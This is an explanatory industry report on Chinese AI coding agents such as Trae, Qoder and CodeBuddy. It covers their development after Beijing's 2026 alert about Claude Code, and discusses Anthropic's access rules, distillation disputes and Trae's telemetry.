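# Chinese AI coding tools after Beijing's July 2026 alert on Claude Code

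## AI coding agents and Claude Code's standing in China

Claude Code is a program from the American company Anthropic that lets software developers hand whole tasks to the company's AI model, Claude. On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a platform under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned that some versions contained a "security backdoor", CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Analysts expected the warning to speed up a shift among Chinese developers towards domestic tools, Chang wrote in *Beyond Claude Code* (2026). It is hard to measure whether it did, because it is unclear how many developers in China used Claude Code before the warning. Anthropic does not offer the program in China, so its users there appear in no national sales figures.

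Press reports named four domestic tools as the likely winners: Trae, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance; Qoder, made by the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba; CodeBuddy, made by Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat; and ZCode, made by Zhipu, a Hong Kong-listed developer of AI models also known as Z.ai. TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026) reports that Trae has combined a coding tool and an office agent (an AI agent for documents and other office work) on one platform since October 2026. In June, before the alert, an executive of ByteDance's enterprise arm named Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as Trae's competitors at a Singapore conference, according to Chen's *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore* (2026).

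### How a coding agent works

A coding agent takes a task described in ordinary words, reads the project's files, plans and makes a change, runs the program and checks the result. Earlier, simpler assistants suggest the next line while the programmer types, and many of them read only the open file.

For example, an online shop's software might have a function that adds up a customer's basket, and a test, which is a short program that runs the function on a known basket and checks the answer. The basket costs 100 before a discount of 10, so the answer should be 90, but the function returns 80 and the test fails. The programmer types "fix the failing tests", the example in Anthropic's user guide, *How Claude Code works*.

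The program on the programmer's computer sends that sentence to the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The model can only return text, so it returns a request to run the tests. The program runs them and sends back the error message. The model then returns a request to search for the function's source file, followed by a request for the file's contents. Once it has both the code and the error, the model can locate the fault (the function subtracts the discount twice) and return an edit. The program saves a copy of the old file, writes the new version and runs the tests again. The job is done if they pass; otherwise, the program sends the new error message to the model and another round begins. Anthropic divides this process into three phases: gathering context, acting and verifying. A long job may involve dozens of such actions.

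The programmer can interrupt at any point, and a setting controls how often the agent must ask for approval. In manual mode, it asks before every file edit and command. In automatic mode, a separate classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions.

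Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. It also sends file contents and command output to the model, so a company whose engineers use the tool is sending parts of its source code to a foreign supplier. Chinese security officers had reason to be uneasy about that before anyone found undisclosed code in the program.

### Model and tool, editor and terminal

Claude is the model that writes the code, and Claude Code is the tool that supplies it with files, carries out actions and manages what the model sees, though people often use one name for both. Engineers call this kind of tool a harness. Zhipu also separates the model from the harness. In early July 2026 it released a harness that turns its GLM-5.2 model into an agent, Shen reported in *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (2026).

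Zhang Chi, who worked for a year as a researcher in ByteDance's AI division before moving to Peking University, considered Claude Code's model more important than its harness. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Zhang said that one of his colleagues had built a modified version of the harness after Claude Code's source code leaked, but called the leak "far from enough". Engineers can run such a harness with a Chinese model like Qwen or DeepSeek, but Zhang doubted that it would be nearly as useful as with Claude. If Zhang was right, a Chinese company could copy the whole harness and still lack the model that programmers wanted. This is one researcher's experience, however, and Chinese models have improved since April.

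The split also means that a developer can change the tool and keep the model, or the reverse. Chinese makers had prepared for this. Qoder lets users plug in several models, and ZCode works with Anthropic's programming interface to ease migration, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code安全漏洞加速国产AI编程工具替代进程，阿里Qoder等受益* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site. It is therefore impossible to tell from installation counts for domestic tools alone whose models write the users' code.

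Coding agents come in two main forms. Some are built into an integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which a programmer writes, runs and debugs code. Others use a command-line interface (CLI), which the user operates from a terminal, a window that accepts only typed commands. Claude Code began as a CLI. ChinaTalk explained to readers who do not program that the user opens a terminal, enters "claude" and describes the job in plain English. Claude Code now also runs as a desktop app and as an extension inside other companies' editors, and Anthropic says the underlying loop is the same in all of them.

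So the choice between an IDE and a CLI is mostly a matter of habit and comfort. It complicates user counts, because a CLI agent can run alongside any editor. A programmer in Hangzhou who edits in Trae and runs Claude Code in a terminal would count as a user of both, so growth in a Chinese IDE is weak evidence that anyone has left Claude Code.

### Anthropic's rules for China

Anthropic's terms of service bar the use of its products in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could previously sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the bar to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. ByteDance,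 Tencent and Alibaba, which all make rivals to Claude Code, could fall under the rule, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder in *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's first reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. Its second, both commercial and strategic, was that Chinese companies could use Claude's output to build competing models. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, as RTÉ noted when it reported the change.

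These are a private company's terms, so Chinese firms that used Claude broke Anthropic's contract but reportedly neither American nor Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), a summary of another Financial Times investigation. Until the summer of 2026, a programmer in Shanghai who used Claude Code risked little more than losing an account. Access, through intermediaries and resellers, was common. Yet Anthropic replied to the NVDB that the people Beijing was advising to uninstall Claude Code were never supposed to have it, Chow reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (2026).

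### Distillation

The worry about competing models concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the Into Asia interview, Zhang gave the example of a company that wants its model to learn mathematics and needs worked solutions to train on. It can pay an expert to write each solution, which is slow and expensive, or it can give the problem to Claude, Gemini or GPT and copy the answer into the training data. AI companies routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when a competitor distils Claude without permission.

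In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot had concentrated on coding and tool use, which coding agents depend on.

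Anthropic and Zhang disagree about how much the copying helped. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. That claim supports its campaign for export controls on AI chips, because it offers another explanation for Chinese progress that might otherwise suggest the controls do not work. Zhang agreed that many Chinese companies take the easy way, and guessed that they now had the best distillation technique anywhere. But Zhang doubted that it had given them much of an advantage, and suspected that they would have done better to build their own data. Neither can settle the question, because Anthropic sees the traffic but not the training runs, and Zhang worked on a mathematics team at a company that Anthropic had not accused.

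Distillation is also hard to spot from a single message. A request for a careful data analysis looks the same whether it comes from an analyst or from a laboratory harvesting answers. Anthropic says a campaign becomes recognisable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical requests. That pushes a company towards monitoring who its users are and where they are located. In China, the resellers who served ordinary programmers were also a channel for distillation, so any measure against one group of users was bound to affect the other. Claude Code's undisclosed check for signs of use from China came out of this effort. An Anthropic employee described it as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). By then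 Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen.

### How many people in China used it

Chinese programmers wanted Claude Code for the same reasons as programmers elsewhere. In January 2026 JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers worldwide for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). Claude Code had the highest user satisfaction of any tool, at 91 per cent, and 18 per cent of developers used it at work, up from roughly 3 per cent in spring 2025. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), also by JetBrains, put the share at 39 per cent worldwide and 47 per cent in the United States for May to July 2026.

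Neither publication gives a figure for Claude Code in China, but most first-hand accounts describe it as popular among AI developers there. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January 2026 and found none who used a Chinese coding tool, though Wang allowed for some confirmation bias. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes the observation in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, toured most of the leading Chinese laboratories that spring. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert calls most AI developers there "obsessed with Claude". Some researchers mentioned their own companies' command-line tools, all of them mentioned building with Claude, and few mentioned Codex. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also describes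 technicians who used Claude Code to build their own models.

Company spending is better evidence of Claude's standing than conversation. ByteDance began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions in 2026, according to five employees whose account OODA Loop relays in *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Ant, the financial company, gave staff corporate accounts. Companies do not usually make such arrangements for a few enthusiasts, especially if they have their own coding tools to promote. A widely read post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, translated by Ding, says that firms generally tolerated Claude Code's use before July. They could not buy it officially, so they left employees to get it themselves and sometimes paid for it. The post also claims that programmers at the big technology companies rarely used their employers'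 own tools.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated in February 2026 that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as NDTV quoted in *Anthropic blocks AI model Claude access*. The figure covers all uses of Claude, not just coding, and he did not specify a period. It still suggests that Chinese customers had brought in substantial revenue before Anthropic cut them off.

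Surveys that cover China give a more cautious picture than these anecdotes. In JetBrains's 2025 survey, 25 per cent of Chinese developers used Cursor, an American code editor with a built-in agent, and 24 per cent used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. *Insights Into China's Developer Landscape* reports that Claude and ChatGPT were "far less represented" than in the rest of the world, and that domestic products such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma played a major part. The survey may well understate Claude Code's use in 2026, because respondents could choose only from a fixed list and Claude Code had barely started its rise in 2025. Still, it reached people whom the visitors to AI laboratories did not. Sixty per cent of Chinese developers work mainly in Java, the language of banks, shops and other large business systems, and the anecdotes barely cover them. Even Zhang, asked whether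 everybody in Chinese AI now used Claude Code, did not think so and preferred Copilot for daily work, but agreed that the agents people used were basically American.

JetBrains reports that Cursor's share among Chinese developers fell from 28 per cent in January 2026 to 16 per cent in its May to July survey, Cursor's steepest drop anywhere. That survey began about two months before the NVDB's alert, so the alert can explain little of the fall. Chinese developers were already changing tools in large numbers before any official told them to. Some Cursor users probably moved to Claude Code, as developers were doing worldwide, and others may have moved to Chinese tools.

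## Trae and Qoder, January 2025 to June 2026

A Chinese developer who gave up Cursor in early 2026 could switch to two domestic editors, ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder. Trae launched in January 2025 as an ordinary-looking editor with free access to American models, and Qoder followed in August. By June 2026 both companies were selling much the same way of working as Anthropic, in which the programmer describes a feature, an agent builds it, and the programmer reviews the result.

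### Two editions of Trae

ByteDance released Trae outside China on 20 January 2025, through a subsidiary in Singapore. The first version ran only on macOS and gave free access to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Trae AI Coding Tool for Developers*. Trae appeared to be a fork of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *AI-Powered Trae IDE Ships from Chinese TikTok Owner* (2025). A fork is a new product that starts from a copy of another program's source code, and Microsoft publishes most of the code for VS Code. Cursor is also a fork of VS Code. Users could therefore bring their plug-ins and settings from either editor into Trae, as *Unveiling Trae*, a spring 2025 analysis by the security firm Unit 221B, points out, and they could presumably leave Trae almost as easily.

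The Chinese edition came out on 3 March 2025. It ran on Doubao-1.5-Pro, ByteDance's general-purpose model, and users could switch to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Trae AI IDE in China with Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek models* (2025). Otherwise it resembled the overseas edition, with code completion, bug fixing and a "builder mode" that created a small application from a description in plain language. Chinese users could later connect other models through their own accounts with the suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*.

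ByteDance called Trae China's first "AI-native" IDE, meaning one designed around AI from the start. This was an exaggeration, since Trae was a fork of a conventional editor. The difference between its foreign and Chinese editions mattered more than the label. The tool was nearly the same in both, but programmers abroad had Claude and GPT-4o, while programmers in China had Doubao and DeepSeek. Favourable foreign reviews of Trae in 2025 therefore partly reflected the quality of Claude, and were of little use to programmers in China for judging their own edition.

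### What SOLO mode changed

Until July 2025, Trae suggested the next piece of code through a function called Cue, answered questions in a chat window, and wrote code on request through an agent. The programmer still did much of the work around the code, such as writing the requirements, installing the necessary software and checking the result in a browser. SOLO mode, which ByteDance launched on 21 July 2025, gave the agent control of those steps too.

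TRAE's recap of the launch event (2025) describes how this worked. The chat moved to the left of the screen, and the right side held four tools that both the user and the agent could operate: a document viewer, the code editor, a terminal and a browser. Wang Haijian, a product manager, asked SOLO for a women's fashion shop and described the style and the main pages. The job then went through five stages:

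1. The agent turned the request into a structured requirements document, which the user could correct.
2. It chose the programming languages and frameworks, and installed them through the terminal.
3. It wrote the code from the requirements document, then looked for errors and fixed them.
4. It started the shop in the built-in browser, where the user could click on any part of a page to change it.
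5. It put the site online.

ByteDance said all this took a few minutes. But a new website is an easy case for a coding agent because there is no existing code to break, and the demonstration did not include anything like the large Java systems that banks and shops use.

In an ordinary chat, the user's requirements are scattered over many messages, and the model may lose track of some. SOLO's requirements document gathered them in one file that the later stages could use. ByteDance called this "context engineering", which means giving the model the information it needs for a decision and little else. At the launch, one of the company's engineers added that the model should also be able to look for more information when it has too little.

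Users could switch from SOLO back to the normal editor at any time. At first, only paying subscribers with an invitation code could use SOLO. In *SOLO is All You Need*, Amber Shen told prospective users on ByteDance's behalf that it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

ByteDance opened SOLO to everyone on 12 November 2025, according to the launch note preserved in hunted.space's *TRAE SOLO*. The new version had two agents. SOLO Builder made web applications from scratch, and SOLO Coder worked on large existing projects. TRAE's user guide *SOLO Coder* describes two main additions. In Plan mode, the agent analyses the request, lists the tasks it intends to carry out, and waits for the user to edit the list, ask the agent to change it, or approve it. SOLO Coder can also pass parts of a job, such as interface design or testing, to other agents. Each agent has its own context, so the details of one task do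 not crowd out those of another.

### The loss of Claude and the arrival of Doubao-Seed-Code

Eight days before that general release, Trae's international edition lost Claude, the model on which SOLO had launched. On 4 November 2025 users shared an email in which ByteDance said Trae would no longer provide Claude because of "service adjustments". GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) lists the main remaining models as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

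The email did not attribute Claude's removal to Anthropic, but KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) did. That explanation fits because Trae's operator, a Singapore company owned by ByteDance, was the sort of firm Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule targeted. The email came two months after Anthropic announced the rule, perhaps because Anthropic took that long to enforce it. Chang and Hsiao wrote incorrectly in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* that the policy prompted Trae to remove Claude immediately.

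ByteDance promised the same high performance as before, but it had relied heavily on Claude. It had twice announced on TRAE's blog that the tool ranked first on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, once with Claude 3.7 and once with Claude 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were strong replacements, so the international edition remained usable. The Chinese edition was unaffected because it had not offered Claude. Still, ByteDance had learnt that an American supplier could withdraw the best-known model in its product at short notice.

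In the same month ByteDance released Doubao-Seed-Code, a programming model, whereas Doubao-1.5-Pro had been a general one. The company now had its own specialised model and its own coding tool, as Anthropic did with Claude and Claude Code. It could adapt each to the other, and no foreign supplier could withdraw either. ChinaTalk reported that the successor, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Code, was available directly in Trae in 2026, but this may have depended on the edition. One ChinaTalk reader had downloaded a copy of Trae that offered only Western models, and could use the new model only by entering a key from a separate coding plan sold by Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

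Owning the model did not put ByteDance ahead of its Chinese rivals. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* reports that Doubao-Seed-Code and Trae "underperformed" against Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's K2. The comparison is loose because Trae is a tool that can run other companies' models. If it is roughly right, the Chinese edition was stronger in app design and distribution, where ByteDance had the most experience, than in its model.

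### ByteDance's rules for its own programmers

The same article's explanation for the weakness is that ByteDance forbade its researchers in 2023 to distil rival models. The rule reportedly caused intense debate inside the company as smaller laboratories overtook its best models. This explanation fits Anthropic's view of distillation better than Zhang Chi's, though ByteDance's models could have fallen behind for other reasons.

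On 28 May 2025 ByteDance's security and risk control department announced a second rule, telling staff that the company would phase out third-party AI development software from 30 June to prevent data leaks. It named the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf and offered Trae in their place. TMTPOST's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025) calls Trae mandatory, while IT Home's *It is said that the third-party AI development software will be disabled* (2025) describes it as an alternative and adds that ByteDance would disable the other tools in batches.

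Alibaba cited similar security concerns when it banned Claude Code a year later. ByteDance's rule also had a commercial benefit, since it gave Trae many professional users who could report faults and had little choice but to keep using the tool.

Despite the 2025 rule, the company was paying for engineers' personal Claude subscriptions in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, which draws on the Financial Times, lists it among the firms that got round Anthropic's restrictions through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or virtual private networks. Perhaps managers made an exception for Claude, or perhaps the rule applied in practice only to editors that competed directly with Trae.

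### What Trae sent to ByteDance

About a week after SOLO's launch, a developer who uses the name segfault22 published *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*. The developer accused Trae of sending telemetry to ByteDance after the user had told it to stop. Telemetry is the automatic reports that a program sends its maker about how it runs and how people use it.

The developer switched off telemetry in Trae's settings and recorded the traffic from the computer. Trae kept contacting ByteDance's servers, more often than before. Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reports about 500 calls in seven minutes, sending roughly 26 megabytes in total. The data included hardware and operating system details, permanent identifiers for the user and the machine, time spent in the program, features used, some project information and disguised file paths.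 The text of the user's code was not among the data listed.

On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader objected that in the recording, the developer had dismissed a prompt to restart the editor, so the new setting might never have taken effect. The developer answered that they had tested it with and without a restart and got the same result. The objection mattered less after 30 July, when ByteDance accepted that data collection continued and said the switch had never covered it. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code* reports that the company changed the settings page to explain that the switch controlled only telemetry from the underlying VS Code framework and did not affect "other Trae tools". Windows Central asked which other tools ByteDance meant and had received no answer when it updated the story.

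The developer had also complained that moderators of Trae's chat server had muted them for discussing tracking. This turned out to be a misunderstanding over a filter for the word "tokens", apparently meant to suppress talk of cryptocurrency. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as a "significant privacy violation" in *ByteDance AI Coding Tool Trae IDE Secretly Collects User Data Despite Opt-Outs* (2025). The entry's summary is AI-generated and adds no measurements, so it is not independent confirmation.

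Unit 221B had examined an earlier version of Trae on a Mac but could not establish whether the telemetry sent to ByteDance included code, because the data was compressed or encrypted. The firm found that Trae made telemetry connections about every 30 seconds, even when nobody was using it, and kept a machine identifier that survived reinstallation. Trae also passed the full contents of open files between its components on the same computer, which an editor with AI completion has to do.

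ByteDance disclosed in TRAE's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that the tool temporarily uploads a project's files to compute embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece of text. The agent can use them to find the code that handles refunds even if the word "refund" never appears in it. ByteDance promised to delete the readable code afterwards and keep only the embeddings and some associated data, but outsiders cannot verify the deletion.

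In August 2025 Trae published a fuller explanation of its data handling. Users could exclude files from the upload. ByteDance might use their chats, including pieces of code, to train models unless they turned on Privacy Mode. Even in Privacy Mode, Trae would collect some telemetry for basic functions and performance monitoring, so users still could not turn off all data collection.

All of this concerned the international edition, which stored its data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. A Chinese company that replaces Claude Code with a domestic tool may no longer have to worry about a foreign supplier, but it still sends its code to a supplier, and Trae's supplier runs businesses in many markets.

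### Qoder and Quest mode

Qoder grew out of Tongyi Lingma, Alibaba's earlier coding assistant, according to The Next Web. It is a complete editor built around an agent. Qoder's website lists several levels of help. The simplest predicts the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. A chat agent plans and builds with the user. In Quest mode, the user delegates a whole task and returns to check the result.

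In a post for developers explaining the thinking behind Quest, Qoder argued that as agents improve, the main limit becomes how clearly developers can say what they want, rather than what the model can do. A vague request produces a plausible program that does the wrong thing, and the programmer may discover this only after the agent has changed dozens of files. The argument suited a Chinese toolmaker, because a better way of writing requirements can help with any model, whoever owns it. But even with a clear specification, a model may still fail to write working code.

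In Quest, the agent writes a document called a Spec, which the programmer approves before any coding starts. Qoder's *Spec-driven* guide divides the Spec into requirements, a design plan, a task breakdown and acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the finished work must meet. For a quick prototype, Qoder's *Agent Mode* guide recommends skipping the Spec and going straight to code.

Users can also choose the model, and Qoder's guide suggests switching to a more powerful one for difficult tasks. Alibaba owns Qoder, but the tool accepts models from several suppliers, so it does not rely only on Alibaba's Qwen models.

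### One feature request in both tools

Amber Shen gives an example of a small but realistic job for SOLO. A programmer who maintains the accounts part of a service types, "Send an email when a user resets their password." The programmer also asks the agent to use the company's existing queue system, which holds messages until the server can send them, and to include the user's IP address and device in the email.

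ByteDance says SOLO searches the project for where password resets happen, reuses the existing queue code, writes the new function and adds tests. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main program. The programmer's first real decision comes when the code is ready for review. If SOLO Coder's Plan mode, which was added later, is switched on, the agent lists its tasks and waits for the programmer's approval before it starts.

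When the user gives Quest the same sentence with the Spec option turned on, it asks questions first. According to Qoder's *Spec-driven development* guide, these are multiple choice, and the user can answer them or let Quest pick the defaults. Here it might ask whether the email should go out after every attempted reset or only after a successful one. The agent then writes the Spec. The design plan would specify where to collect the IP address and how to queue the message. One acceptance criterion might be that each successful reset produces exactly one email.

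The programmer reads the Spec before any code exists. If it doesn't cover what happens when the queue is unavailable, and the programmer wants the password reset to go through anyway, they can comment on that part or explain it in the chat. The agent then revises the document. When the programmer is satisfied, they click "Build". Quest shows a to-do list and the files it has changed, and it accepts new requirements while it works. If someone asks halfway through for an English version of the email as well, Quest adjusts the plan. At the end, the programmer reviews the changes and commits them, which records them in the project's history.

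The main difference is when the programmer finds a misunderstanding. Correcting a line in a plan takes seconds, while correcting finished code may mean redoing the job. For one email, though, reading a four-part document could easily take longer than fixing the code, so the Spec makes more sense for a change that touches many files. From November 2025, Plan mode also brought SOLO closer to Quest. The two still differed slightly, in that Trae let users edit the plan by hand, while Qoder advised them to ask the agent to do it so that it would keep track of the changes.

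Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and show a successful job. Neither company reports how often the pull request or the finished Quest was good enough to use.

### Parallel tasks, expert teams and shared knowledge in Qoder 1.0

Once an agent can work alone for half an hour, the programmer has time to start another. Qoder 1.0 is therefore designed more for managing several jobs than for working on one. Quest keeps its tasks in a list and can show several side by side.

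Agents working at the same time can break each other's work, for example when one renames a function while another is writing code that calls it. Qoder addresses this with a feature of Git, the standard system for recording changes to code. In what Qoder calls the Worktree environment, a task gets its own working copy of the project, and the main version stays the same until the programmer merges the result. This keeps agents from interfering with each other as they work, but incompatible changes can still conflict at the merge, and someone has to resolve the conflict.

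Qoder has an Experts Mode for larger jobs. Qoder's *Task management* guide describes a "Team Lead" agent that breaks the task down and assigns the parts to specialists. One builds the interface, another builds the server behind it, a third tests the work and a fourth reviews the code. They work in parallel, and the Team Lead combines the results. This arrangement would suit an online booking system, whose pages and database are fairly separate, but the password email is too small a job to divide.

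With a single agent, Qoder users can click "Revert" to restore the files to their state before the latest round of work. Experts Mode lacks this button, even though its several agents may have changed far more code. Programmers who know how to use Git can still undo the changes that way.

Several agents also need the same information about the project. Repo Wiki provides some of this by analysing the code and producing structured documentation. For the account service, this might include a page on how password resets work and which other parts of the program depend on them. Trae's embeddings serve a similar purpose, but a programmer cannot read them and notice mistakes, as they can with a wiki page. A mistake that nobody notices could mislead every agent that consults the page.

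Qoder also keeps a memory between tasks. Qoder promised in its release note for Quest 1.0, a version of the mode that came before Qoder 1.0, that Quest would remember the user's style and keep learning new techniques. A programmer who always wants error messages in a certain form, for example, should not have to repeat that in every request. Skills are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work, so the user should not have to repeat those either. The Quest workspace links to wiki pages, memories and skills, so the user can check what the tool has stored.

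These features may have made Qoder harder to leave. Developers can easily move source code from one fork of VS Code to another, but a year of memories and working habits may be harder to transfer. If Chinese developers switched tools after July 2026, those who had used an agent only for occasional questions had less to lose than teams that had built their routines around one.

Trae had many of the same features by then. SOLO could run several tasks in one project, and SOLO Coder had its own teams of specialist agents. In June 2026 ByteDance turned SOLO into TRAE Work, a product for office staff as well as developers, according to *TRAE Work Explained* (2026). After that, a growing number of Trae users could be people who don't write code.

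## CodeBuddy, CodeGeeX and ZCode, to June 2026

Tencent expanded from coding into office work, as ByteDance did, but gave its office agent a separate name, WorkBuddy. Its older coding tool, CodeBuddy, had grown from a plug-in into three products by September 2025. Zhipu first sold programmers a subscription to its GLM models for use inside Claude Code, and later built its own coding agent for its desktop tool, ZCode.

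### CodeBuddy as plug-in, IDE and CLI

CodeBuddy began as Tencent Cloud AI Code Assistant, a plug-in for VS Code and the JetBrains editors. Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud AI Code Assistant Is Free for A Limited Time* describes an early version that completed code, wrote code from comments, explained existing code, drafted tests, translated between programming languages and answered technical questions. Programmers still had to do the rest of the work themselves. In March 2026 Tencent was still telling users to search the plug-in stores for "Tencent Cloud Code Assistant".

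The plug-in later gained an agent mode called Craft, which writes and rewrites several files from one plain-language instruction. Moge, a software directory, also lists CodeBuddy as the first Chinese coding assistant to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. Such directories often repeat what makers tell them, so this claim may be Tencent's own.

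Tencent then built a full IDE. At first users needed an invitation code to try it, and they got 500 free conversations, according to Product Hunt's *CodeBuddy IDE*. GMT8 Press (2025) reported that Tencent opened the IDE to everyone on 9 September 2025 and released a CLI called CodeBuddy Code. The CLI is the closest of the three to the original Claude Code.

Tencent Cloud's *Overview*, updated in March 2026, recommends the IDE for product managers, designers, beginners and developers who build whole applications. It recommends the plug-in for programmers who want to keep their editor, and the CLI for senior developers and operations engineers.

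Suppose a restaurant chain wants a booking website. A product manager could describe it in a few sentences in the IDE and get a structured requirements document. CodeBuddy could turn a hand-drawn sketch of the booking page into a detailed mock-up, and convert mock-ups into code through its built-in connection to Figma, a design program. Tencent's CloudBase or Supabase, an outside service, would supply the database and user log-ins. The product manager could then put a trial version online with one click and send colleagues the link.

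The programmer who maintains the chain's mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, would more likely choose the plug-in, because it also works in WeChat's developer tools. The engineer in charge of the servers could use the CLI to run commands, handle files and make network requests.

The IDE turns a short description into a working site in much the same way as Trae's SOLO mode. Tencent's advantage is that it owns both the coding tool and WeChat, the platform on which mini programs run. Because CodeBuddy comes in three forms, "CodeBuddy user" is a vague term that covers both someone who accepts an occasional completion in a JetBrains editor and someone who hands entire jobs to an agent.

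### Models in China and abroad

CodeBuddy's models varied by form and edition. For the plug-in, Moge lists DeepSeek and Tencent's own Hunyuan models. When the IDE and CLI opened in September 2025, GMT8 Press named only DeepSeek for the Chinese edition, with unlimited use. The international edition offered GPT and Gemini, with a quota for the more advanced models. Trae had the same split between its Chinese and international editions.

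Tencent featured another company's model most prominently in its new CodeBuddy products, whereas Trae had started in China with ByteDance's own model. Jiang Qingyun, a developer of AI agents, considered Tencent's own models relatively weak, according to TMTPost's *腾讯、阿里、字节，大战AI办公*, an article on the contest between Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance in office software.

Testers of the IDE had also had access to Claude. Anthropic announced its ownership rule five days before the public opening, and GMT8 Press's report on the opening did not mention Claude. The report named GPT and Gemini only as examples, however, so Claude may still have been available. *China's AI Ban by Claude* (Jin Daily AI Trivia, 2025) noted that Claude had disappeared from both Tencent's tools and Trae by early November. As with Trae, Tencent's loss of Claude probably affected only the international edition.

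By July 2026 Tencent also sold the Token Plan, a subscription to large language models. Tencent Cloud's set-up guide *CodeBuddy* explains how to use the plan in the IDE and the CLI.

### Use inside Tencent

Tencent Cloud says on its international website that more than 50 per cent of Tencent's research and development staff use CodeBuddy. It also says that the tool is based on Hunyuan's code model and helps departments train and integrate their own code models.

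Tencent does not date the figure or explain what counts as use, so an engineer who opens the plug-in once a month might count as much as one who works with it all day. The figure also doesn't distinguish between the plug-in, the IDE and the CLI. The plug-in is the oldest of the three and requires the smallest change of habit, so it may account for most of the total.

The Zhihu post that Ding translated claims that programmers at the big technology companies rarely used their employers' tools. This seems to contradict Tencent, but both could be right, since an engineer could leave CodeBuddy's completions on in an editor and give harder jobs to Claude Code in a terminal. Tencent would count that engineer as a user, though the post might not.

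### WorkBuddy

Tencent released WorkBuddy in March 2026. It works on documents, spreadsheets and other files on the user's computer. Users can direct it from a phone and send the result to a colleague through WeChat. They can choose among several models, including Hunyuan, DeepSeek, GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, and pay for them with points, so Tencent can earn money even when a customer prefers a competitor's model.

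An office agent works much like a coding agent. To turn a folder of sales figures into a report, the model sends the program a command to list the files, reads them, writes a document and checks it. Jiang told TMTPost that almost nobody except programmers had let an AI work directly on their files until the "lobster" craze, named after OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on people's own computers. WorkBuddy arrived just as office workers who weren't programmers were becoming interested.

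WorkBuddy is better understood as an offshoot of CodeBuddy that took the methods of a coding agent to a much larger group of customers, though the evidence that it came from CodeBuddy is thin. It did not replace CodeBuddy. Tencent was still updating CodeBuddy's documentation in July 2026, and the research firm Analysys listed the two separately in its ranking of office agents for the second quarter. TMTPost's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月*, an August 2026 article about Alibaba's position in AI coding, says that CodeBuddy was "iterated" into WorkBuddy. That wrongly suggests a replacement, because the Chinese verb (迭代) usually refers to developing a new version of a product.

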